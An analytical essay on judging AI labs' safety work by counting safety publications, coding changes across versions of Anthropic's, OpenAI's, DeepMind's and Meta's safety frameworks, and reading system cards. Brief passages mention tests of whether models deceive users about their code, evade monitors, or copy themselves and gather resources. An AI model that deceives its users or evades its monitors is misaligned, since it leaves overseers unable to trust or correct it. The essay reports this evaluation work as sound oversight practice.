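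A program collected the titles and dates, and a Google language model estimated from each title alone how likely the document was to be about safety, capabilities, or something else. Finke converted each safety estimate to a yes or no, then fitted a smooth curve for each company to show how the share of documents about safety changed over time.

OpenAI's share rose, DeepMind's rose slightly, and Anthropic's fell steadily. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023, and that people judging only by current output might rank it equal to OpenAI. Finke also offered a more innocent explanation, that safety research had remained the same share of Anthropic's work while the teams behind products such as Claude Code had started to publish more.

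The falling line is weak evidence, because Finke's program missed a good deal of Anthropic's safety work. The company's alignment researchers have their own website, and many of their posts never appear on the main research page. An incomplete list of such posts has at least fifteen, which is a lot compared with a sample of 86. One of them, "Putting up Bumpers" (2025), proposes aligning AI through continuous testing and overlapping safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, cites that post when describing Anthropic's research agenda.

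Suppose Anthropic's main page had 30 posts in a year and 10 of them, or 33%, were about safety. Adding 15 safety posts from the other site would raise the share to 25 out of 45, or 56%. If safety researchers gradually moved their posts to their own site, the share on the main page would fall even if they published more than before. A model that classifies posts by title alone can also make mistakes, since the title "Putting up Bumpers" gives little indication that the post is about AI safety.

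A more basic objection is that these counts miss the work labs do not publish. Labs seldom publish research that would help a competitor build a better model, but they often have no commercial reason to hide safety research. Safety therefore probably makes up a much larger share of a lab's publications than of its research. The published share can also rise just because a lab becomes more secretive. If a lab has 100 research projects a year, 10 of them on safety, and publishes those 10 along with 40 of the others, safety makes up 20% of its publications. If it then publishes only 10 of the others, the share rises to 50%, even though its research has not changed.

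Labs may well have become more secretive during the period Finke studied. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that companies and universities published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep drop at DeepMind. They mention reports that DeepMind was withholding papers for competitive reasons, and also note that it had changed from a research lab into the developer of Google's Gemini models.

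DeepMind's share is also hard to compare with the others because the lab publishes a lot of science that has little to do with language models. These papers reveal no commercial secrets, so DeepMind can release them freely, and each one lowers safety's share. DeepMind's index also lists research papers, while the other two samples consist of posts that companies chose to put on their blogs. Finke thinks DeepMind's figure is the closest of the three to the share of researchers' time that goes to safety. But Finke also reports that safety researchers there described trouble getting resources or permission to publish. If permission is the obstacle, even DeepMind's figure understates the share of time spent on safety.

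The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so relabeling one post would move a typical year's share by 17 percentage points. Finke acknowledged most of these limits and called the Future of Life Institute's index a much better version of the exercise.

For the index, by contrast, seven outside experts grade nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, one of which is whether a company publishes research relevant to extreme risks. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ for "existential safety", the category that includes this research, and DeepMind got a D. Anthropic still came first overall. The grades can take quality into account, which a count of titles can't, but they don't measure how much safety research a lab does. The experts decide for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges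 that it can't independently verify what companies report.

### Safety's share of published papers

Larger studies also show that safety takes up a growing share of published AI research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure leaves out one conference that had not yet taken place.

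| Study | Papers counted | Period | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Accepted at three conferences | 2026, part-year | 8.3% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Accepted at three conferences | 2025 | 6.1% |
| Silva | Accepted at ten conferences | 2025 | 6.4% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from five companies | January 2020 to March 2025 | 16% |
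| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from six universities | January 2020 to March 2025 | 12% |

The two conference studies give similar results for 2025, but they are not fully independent, because they cover some of the same papers and both used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Strauss and colleagues report higher figures, partly because they counted only generative AI papers and used a broader definition that includes reliability and the behaviour of products already on the market.

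The conference figures describe the whole field, and most of the growth came from outside the labs and the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text was available had a known safety organisation or funder behind them. Safety's share of papers at the three conferences quadrupled from 1.5% in 2023 to 6.1% in 2025. A lab that doubled the safety share of its own publications over those years would still have moved towards safety more slowly than the field.

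The study from Strauss and colleagues comes closer to measuring the labs. They examined 2,157 generative AI papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and classified 383 (18%) as being about safety or reliability. The share was 16% after they divided the credit for joint papers, so that if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper.

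A lab's total can change a great deal depending on how a study credits papers written with other institutions. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts 107 safety papers with at least one DeepMind author, but DeepMind led only 42 of them. OpenAI has 74 and Anthropic 51 when every paper with an author from the lab is counted. A lab whose researchers often join university projects would look far more active by that count than by a count of only the papers it led.

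The 16% also mostly reflects DeepMind, which accounts for 969 of the 1,527 corporate papers after the adjustment for authorship. OpenAI has 64 and Anthropic 62. If Anthropic had published nothing about safety in those five years, the average would have fallen by at most four percentage points, so the figure can't be used to check a claim about Anthropic or OpenAI.

Definitions make a large difference here too. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It covers fewer companies and a shorter period than Strauss and colleagues did, but it also counts only technical research on developing AI safely.

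### Which safety topics appear in print

A lab could keep publishing the same share of safety papers while moving from hard problems to commercially useful ones, so some researchers look at the papers' subjects as well as their number. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* sorts 80 papers into nine approaches and considers companies' incentives to pursue each. It finds few or no papers in three areas where it does not expect those incentives to grow much stronger.

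Silva found that three subjects made up 72% of safety papers at the ten conferences: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment training, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Only 28 of the 2,182 papers (1.3%) were mainly about deception by models, biological risks, tests for dangerous capabilities, or controlling untrustworthy models. These subjects are among those that labs' safety frameworks emphasise most.

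This striking contrast doesn't show that labs neglect those dangers. Labs publish most of their dangerous-capability tests in system cards, which conferences don't review and which Strauss and colleagues deliberately left out. A lab also has good reason not to publish details of how its model could help someone make a pathogen. Conference papers may therefore be the worst place to look for evidence of labs' work on the risks that worry them most.

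Silva studied whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 abstracts named Black communities, and about one in nine mentioned any harm to people or social groups. The share of safety papers can therefore rise without those papers addressing many of the harms that people associate with AI.

Other studies also find gaps in what companies write about. *Brainrot* (2026) reviews the safety topics that seven AI developers and the research community emphasised. It finds that cyberattacks and weapons gained attention over the previous two years, while addiction and the loss of skills through over-reliance on AI received little. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and that none covered addiction.

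Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that prioritizes catastrophic risks. Legal caution could also explain part of it. They point out that records of how people use a deployed product may expose its maker to lawsuits, and a company worried about this might study addiction carefully without publishing anything. Labs may also be paying more attention to cyberattacks simply because models have become much better at them.

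### What a better count would need

A more reliable study would begin with a fixed list of sources for each lab, including specialist sites such as the one Finke missed. When a lab opened a new site, the researcher could report the trend with and without it. Even careful researchers can miss important documents. Strauss and colleagues' data lacked the full version of one of OpenAI's most cited papers, on training models to follow instructions, and included only an earlier version with no citation figures.

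Researchers should take the text from archived copies made soon after publication. Comparing these with the current pages would also show what the lab had deleted or retagged, which may be more interesting than the word counts. Researchers should report counts per thousand words, keep blog posts and papers separate, and compare a partial year with the same months of earlier years. They should also leave out product and committee names, and read a sample of each common word's uses from every year to check that its meaning hasn't changed.

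Hand checks matter even for simple counts. Wilfley and colleagues' yearly counts of "ethics" add up to 16, but their own reading of the articles implies at least 21 uses of the word and its variants. The yearly counts may have left out forms such as "ethical". Whatever the reason, a gap of at least five is large for such a rare word.

Silva's checks are a useful example for sorting papers by topic. A second language model, from a different company, reclassified samples of the papers. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main aim of a paper, but because 77% of the papers met that criterion, they would often have agreed by chance. One of the researchers then judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed and sided with the original label in 96 (73%).

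This procedure can't find mistakes that both models made, because nobody looked at the papers on which they agreed. Checking a random sample of those papers would catch some of these mistakes. It would also be better to have several readers, as ClimateBERT's creators did, and not to tell them what the researchers hoped to find.

None of this would reveal research that labs keep secret, so safety's share of publications would still be a poor guide to its share of the work. Unlike a count of papers, Anthropic's estimate that safety research used 6% of its research compute in one week covers unpublished projects.

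Researchers could avoid the unknown denominator by counting people instead of papers. The number of employees named on a lab's safety publications is a rough minimum for how many of its staff work on safety, and researchers could track it from year to year. If a lab announced that it was expanding its safety research while fewer of its employees signed safety papers each year, researchers could ask it about the discrepancy. The explanation might be that the lab had stopped letting those employees publish.

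## Comparing successive versions of safety frameworks

A lab's safety framework is easier to follow over time than its blog posts, because each version replaces the last, is written for much the same readers and often comes with a list of changes. But readers who don't compare the versions systematically will notice only the edits that made the news.

### Coding a clause

One way to compare two versions is to record, for each clause, who must act, what triggers the duty, how firmly the lab commits itself, and who can check whether it complied. "Will" and "commit to" are firm, "aim to" and "strive to" are weaker, and "may" leaves the lab free to do nothing. A clause has become weaker if its trigger is harder to reach, its verb is less firm, or fewer people can check compliance.

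Anthropic's testing schedule is a simple example. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) said it would test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval from three months to six. The actor and the verb stayed the same, but the clause is weaker because the duty arises half as often. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to test often at the expense of testing well. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) also admits that it slightly missed the old deadline just before relaxing it, finishing its last tests under that rule three days late.

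In December 2025, METR compared twelve frameworks more coarsely, recording whether each contained each of nine elements. All twelve had some form of accountability and a plan for updates. Nine set conditions for halting the release of a model, and seven covered how testers would bring out a model's full abilities. This method is good for finding gaps, but it doesn't show how firm a commitment is. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and counted the company among the eight with conditions for halting development. Anthropic could still be counted among them under its current policy, although its halting conditions now apply in far fewer situations.

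### The pause clause

Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its 2023 models at ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models but could not yet meet the safety requirements for their level.

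Under the policy, if a test gave a warning during training and the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue. If they were not ready, it would pause training and investigate. If the warning was a false alarm, Anthropic would design new tests and update the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If it had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them.

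Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It could loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In a footnote, it said other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own, since that would invite a "race to the bottom". *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's submission to the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

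By May 2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect, the company had more ways to avoid a pause. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If no interim measures were good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from customers, or delete its weights if it could not secure them. The commitment to delete weights was firmer than in the 2023 text. Anthropic would also pause training any equally capable model until the ASL-3 security was in place.

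Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the latest version on 2 December, promises a delay in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has doubled the pace of AI progress. (Doubling is a high bar. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines compute and methods, it would have to improve 9 × 9 = 81-fold.)

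In the first situation, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
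|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model nears the next safety level before the safeguards are ready | A model needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not ready | A model could automate AI research, and Anthropic is well ahead or all its rivals are careful |
| Firmness | "Commit to pause" | "Will pause training", with interim measures as an alternative for existing models | "Will delay" in those situations, "strongly consider pausing" in others |
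| Effect of rivals' conduct | None, except in an extreme emergency | May justify lower safeguards | Determines whether the promise applies |
| Who can check | The board and an independent trust, with test results published where possible | The same, with key test materials published | The same, plus readers of regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside reviewers |

The new clause doesn't cover the situation in which a careless rival is close behind or ahead, although Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause even in that case. This may well be the usual situation, since Dario Amodei has written that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If so, Anthropic will seldom have the lead that the clause's first situation requires. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often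 lack the information to tell whether either of the clause's situations applies.

### What Anthropic added

Version 3.0 introduced a requirement that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether the benefits justify the danger. Anthropic must also analyse an individual model sooner in some cases, for instance within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses much greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed. In 2023 it promised only to publish test results where possible.

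According to its table of contents, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) runs past page 80 and includes sections on unreleased models, the limits of the company's monitoring, and changes to the policy since the previous report.

The safety roadmap is a list of dated goals. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments" and that it will "strive to avoid" making them easier just because it cannot meet them. Both phrases would score low for firmness, but a dated goal is easy to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished one goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal system at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. In May, Anthropic had postponed its "Moonshot R&D" goal. Anthropic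 grades itself in both cases, so the record is better evidence about timing than about quality.

Of the policy's additions, outside review has the largest gap between how demanding it sounds and what it requires. Reviewers get a nearly complete version of a risk report, cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish their disagreements. But the policy automatically requires a review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. In other cases, Anthropic will "work toward" the practice. Version 3.2 strengthened this by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, demand a review and veto the reviewer.

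Anthropic thus gave outsiders more to read and its trustees more power. But while the old version committed Anthropic in advance to stopping, the new documents let it decide whether to continue, even if they reveal that it is taking a large risk.

### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the overall danger depends on several developers. It argued that if the careful ones paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and those who had paused would lose their ability to do safety research.

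This is a serious argument, but Anthropic considered a version of it in 2023 and rejected it in the footnote about a race to the bottom. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". A critic can ask why it gave up the promise before anyone had tested it, and a defender can answer that changing a promise in advance is more honest than waiting until it becomes inconvenient.

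The argument also justifies some changes better than others. Version 2.2 required ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by state-level attackers, for a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. For the nearest equivalent in version 3.4, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and lists state-level security as a recommendation for the industry. A company does not need its rivals' cooperation to guard its own servers. Anthropic could reply that its security achieves little if thieves can get an equally dangerous model elsewhere, but that holds only while a rival has such a model.

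Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expects some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He argues that they misread the old policy, because Anthropic could always revise it and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He is right that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but his claim about the warning fits version 2.2 better than version 1.0, which made such an exception only for an emergency in which catastrophe was imminent.

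*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, narrowly sides with Anthropic. It argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company would not follow in practice, though the net effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. This argument assumes that Anthropic would have broken the old promise. If there was a reasonable chance that Anthropic would have kept it, the edit gave up something of value.

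### What Anthropic did next

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the clause, Amodei said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights from theft and to improve its alignment. According to Lotz, Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

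*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. If these figures are right, Anthropic's investment in safety rose in the year it dropped the promise, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the edit had marked a general retreat from safety.

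The delay is harder to interpret than the transfers. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, so it could be a real sacrifice. But outsiders don't know the original schedule, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the news, so investors evidently did not regard the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic may also have been responding to critics rather than changing its priorities, since days before its stock-market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

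The delay shows that Anthropic did not need the old clause to pause. In version 3.1, it had added a sentence clarifying that it remained free to do so. The clause would have mattered if Anthropic had wanted to continue but had been required to stop. No such case since February is publicly known, and one would be difficult to identify because Anthropic no longer uses the thresholds that would have triggered the pause.

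Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also contains a pause clause. Amodei calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The clause names who would stop and commits to it fairly firmly, but the trigger is a change of belief inside the company, which outsiders can't check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and hardly argues for it. Without that argument, readers can't work out what evidence would change Amodei's mind.

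The essay also proposes a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of that. Version 3.0 likewise has one standard for the industry and a lower one that the company will meet on its own.

### Smaller edits

Two edits Anthropic made in the spring of 2025 are more closely connected to something it did afterwards. In 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On 31 March 2025 it dropped a later form of that promise, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels. On 14 May, in what it called a minor revision, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

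Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. By then it had described which capabilities would require ASL-4, but had left the safeguards for that level to a future update. The 2023 text would have required it to do more before training such a model. Whether the insider edit was equally necessary depends on how well Anthropic could defend against theft by its own staff, which it has not disclosed in detail. The company argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people bypassing a model's safeguards, and that an employee stealing the weights would add little. That may be correct, but a change to a security standard in the week before a company has to meet it deserves more suspicion than the same change a year earlier.

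Anthropic also removed the clauses that came closest to describing safety investment. In version 1.0, it promised to budget for a pause and specified using 1% of compute to bring out a model's full abilities in testing. It replaced the compute figure with a general requirement in 2024. Version 2.2 included an estimate that ASL-3 security would take roughly 5–10% of employees. Version 3.4 has none of these, only a duty on the Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources". The deletions removed the few numbers that an outsider could have compared with a headcount, but they don't show that Anthropic cut anything, and it still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections.

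Some edits make a policy stricter in one way and looser in another. In version 3.0, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models that could significantly help expert teams cause harm "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. From version 3.3, the harm only has to be comparable to COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model must also be able to substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which probably makes the threshold harder to reach. A reader who coded only the level of harm would record a stricter policy.

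Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research more than once since February. This threshold matters more because it helps determine when the company must delay and when it must bring in outside reviewers. In July, Anthropic specified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools were only keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. It reasoned that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold was meant to catch a sudden acceleration. Meanwhile, Claude was leading a rapidly growing share of the company's research and development. The July edit does not appear to have released Anthropic from any existing duty, but it may postpone future ones.

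### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and METR still listed it as current that December. In it, OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability in a tracked category until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. Models with "Critical" capability require safeguards even during development. These clauses are firm, but OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient.

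Version 2 no longer tracked persuasion, the ability to change what people believe or do. OpenAI said it would handle that risk through other policies, such as its limits on political campaigning. In earlier system cards, OpenAI had rated several models, including o1 and GPT-4.5, as "Medium" for persuasion, a level that did not prevent release. But it released o3 the day after the new framework and gave it no persuasion rating, so outsiders cannot tell whether o3 would have been the first model to reach "High", or whether dropping the category affected its release.

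OpenAI also added that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Because the clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements, the weak wording of "may" gives the company more freedom. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment publicly, which makes the clause easier to check than most exceptions. By the end of 2025 it had announced none, and the edit had no visible effect.

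Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the capabilities the lab monitors, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking a similar one. OpenAI's edit alone therefore does not prove that commercial labs were losing interest in persuasion. The two labs may have disagreed about how dangerous persuasive models are, or about which document should cover them.

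DeepMind's other changes were mixed. In its first framework, from May 2024, it presented itself as going first and hoping others would follow. In the second, from February 2025, it made some safeguards depend on whether other developers adopted them, and wrote that it "might" put a model on hold if its precautions were inadequate. It also lowered the security it recommended for some capabilities and raised it for models that could speed up AI research. It is hard to connect a later release to these edits, because "might" commits DeepMind to so little that almost any decision would be consistent with it.

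Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, has some of the firmest wording. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk, "we will stop development". The trigger is much less firm, because Meta defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that only matched what competitors already offered would not seem to count. Meta's threshold therefore becomes harder to reach as other companies release more capable models, even if the framework's text stays the same.

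Most of the other labs avoid this by fixing the point of comparison. OpenAI compares the help its models give novices seeking biological weapons with what they could get from the tools available in 2021. DeepMind's baseline for the same danger is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is the best AI models of 2023. Comparing only successive versions of each document would miss this difference, because it concerns how the clauses apply over time while their text stays the same.

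### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

The clearest deletion by any large AI developer was in Google's AI principles, rather than in a safety framework. Google published the principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. They listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, a broader commitment that is much harder to break.

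Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. Unlike most framework edits, this one came with an explanation that made clear what kind of customer the company wanted.

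After the deletion, the US Defense Department gave Google a contract worth up to $200 million for AI work in July 2025, and in December it chose Google's Gemini as the first model on an AI platform for its staff. The deletion may not have been necessary for either, because Google had already shared in a large Pentagon cloud contract in 2022, while the pledge was in force, and the 2018 principles expressly allowed military work other than weapons. Anthropic, which kept its own restrictions, won a similar contract, also in July 2025.

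Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration in February 2026, over surveillance and autonomous weapons, is better evidence of what a company can lose over such a pledge. Google had dropped its written objection to similar uses a year earlier. The deletion showed that Google was willing to consider work it had once ruled out, which is evidence of its priorities even if no known contract depended on the change.

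### Why a vaguer document can be weaker or more realistic

A safety rule can specify a precise margin that nobody knows how to measure. In 2023, Anthropic aimed for its tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level in effective compute. A year later, it admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It replaced the number with a requirement to make informal estimates. The new wording is vaguer, but it describes what the company can do more accurately.

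Vague wording also leaves decisions to whoever interprets it. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would have paused training after a failed test unless the next level's security was ready. In version 3.4, the standard for the most dangerous models is a "strong argument" that they will not cause a catastrophe, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether Anthropic's own argument is adequate. They might be stricter than any fixed test, particularly about a danger the test's designers had not thought of, but they also work for a company that wants to release the model. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on how dangerous its rivals' models are, the board and the trust must approve it too.

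Length is no better as a guide. Labs sometimes add exceptions that they would have claimed anyway, which makes a document longer and more candid. Other additions describe committees and review procedures. In version 3.4, Anthropic devotes about two pages to outside review, far more than to its promises to delay, but readers can infer little from that length about how often reviews will take place.

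One way to test a clause is to ask what event would show that the lab had broken it. Anthropic could report in 2024 that it had missed a deadline by three days because the deadline was an exact number of months. The deadline may have been arbitrary, and missing it probably did no harm, but readers learned that the company checked its own compliance and was willing to publish an embarrassing result. A requirement to make a strong argument can't be missed by a measurable amount. When a lab replaces a number with a judgment, readers can learn whether it is keeping its word only if someone outside the lab sees the judgment and is free to disagree publicly.

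## Reading system cards for depth, timing and omissions

A system card reflects a lab's conduct more directly than a blog post does, because someone has to run a test before the lab can report the result. Unless the lab invented its results, which would now risk a penalty in California, at least as much testing took place as the card reports.

That limit can be very low. Building a good test takes expertise and time, but rerunning an automated one on the next model costs little. A lab might repeat forty old tests for less than it would spend developing a new one, so the number of new tests is better evidence of current effort than the total. The lab also decides which results to publish. If a model failed four of forty tests, the lab could report only the other 36 and show a perfect record without stating anything false.

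### What to record

Page count is the easiest thing to record and probably the least informative. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reviews the card Anthropic published in June 2026, which it puts at 319 pages, and skips some of them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) remarks that a system card has to include a lot of material "in case something goes wrong", but that this material looks exactly as one would expect. Such pages may protect the lab without telling readers much about how hard it looked for problems. The share of a card given to each subject is a little more useful, since it shows which dangers the lab chose to write about at length.

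A count of tests should separate the ones that affect a decision from the ones that don't, because a lab could double the number of the second kind without making it any harder for a model to pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) makes this fairly easy. For biological and chemical dangers, it lists the evaluations used to decide whether the model has "High" or "Critical" capabilities, and puts "additional informational assessments" under a separate heading.

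Readers also need to know how the lab ran each test and what result would have worried it. A poorly chosen prompt can make a capable model look harmless, and a score of 60% on a biology test means little without a human expert's score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests in enough detail for outsiders to assess them. It builds on earlier checklists. Under one of them, testers should state their prompting methods and compute budgets, give scores for comparison, and register their analysis in advance. Advance registration would help most with omissions, because readers could compare the tests a lab planned with the ones it reported.

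The remaining things to record are who outside the lab tested the model and what access they had, how many days passed between the model's release and the card's publication, and which tests in the previous card are missing from this one.

### GPT-4's card and its successors

GPT-4's system card, from March 2023, is a useful starting point because it was unusually thorough for its time. The table compares it with two recent cards each from OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies now publish so often that a single card gives an incomplete picture.

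| | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 (September and November 2026) | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 (June and September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 60 pages | More than 70 pages for GPT-6 Astra | 319 pages, then more than 200 |
| Main subjects | Twelve kinds of risk, from false answers to weapons | Alignment, monitoring and dangerous capabilities | Safety, alignment and the model's own welfare |
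| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | None | "High" and "Critical" | Set in the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Outside testers | More than 50 experts and the Alignment Research Center | Include the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and SecureBio | Include the Center for AI Safety |
| Publication | Same day as the model | Same day for GPT-6.2 | With the model |

The biggest improvement in system cards is that readers can now compare a test result with a threshold the lab set beforehand, though the lab still interprets the result. OpenAI published GPT-4's card six months before any lab had a safety framework, so readers could learn what the model did in tests but not what result would have stopped its release.

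The subjects have changed as well. GPT-4's card is mostly about what people might do with the model or what it might get wrong. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), about 50 of the first 70 pages cover alignment and "monitorability", which is roughly how well people can detect what a model is doing. Some tests examine whether the model respects warnings, deceives users about its code, or can evade a monitor.

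This shift is weak evidence of a change in OpenAI's priorities. GPT-4 mostly answered questions, while newer models work on their own for hours and have many more chances to misbehave. OpenAI therefore has more to test and report, much as companies with higher emissions tend to disclose more.

Cards also differ in how many products they cover. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also covers Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. An addendum may be enough for a model that differs little from its predecessor, but addenda would lower the average length of OpenAI's reports even if the company tested every model equally well.

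Page counts can fall for equally harmless reasons. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes the September card as having "200+" pages, apparently fewer than the June card, but Anthropic could have cut repetition without removing any tests. The two cards still total more than 500 pages in twelve weeks, over eight times the length of GPT-4's card.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) finds that GPT-4's system card disclosed more about how OpenAI enforced its usage policies than the company disclosed for o3 two years later. The GPT-4 card explained how human reviewers and automated systems looked for misuse, and when OpenAI would warn, suspend or ban a user. The o3 card included little about enforcement beyond a note that the model could refuse to make an image if a request might break the rules.

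### How much outside testers could see

Naming an outside tester in a system card does not show how much that tester could learn. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and not much time. They propose describing each arrangement by these three features and define three levels. These range from only using the model as a customer would, with minimal information about it, to examining its internal workings with comprehensive information.

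The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources. It had access to early versions but not the one OpenAI released, and it could not train the model further for the task. The results were reassuring, but they did not show what the released model could do with extra training.

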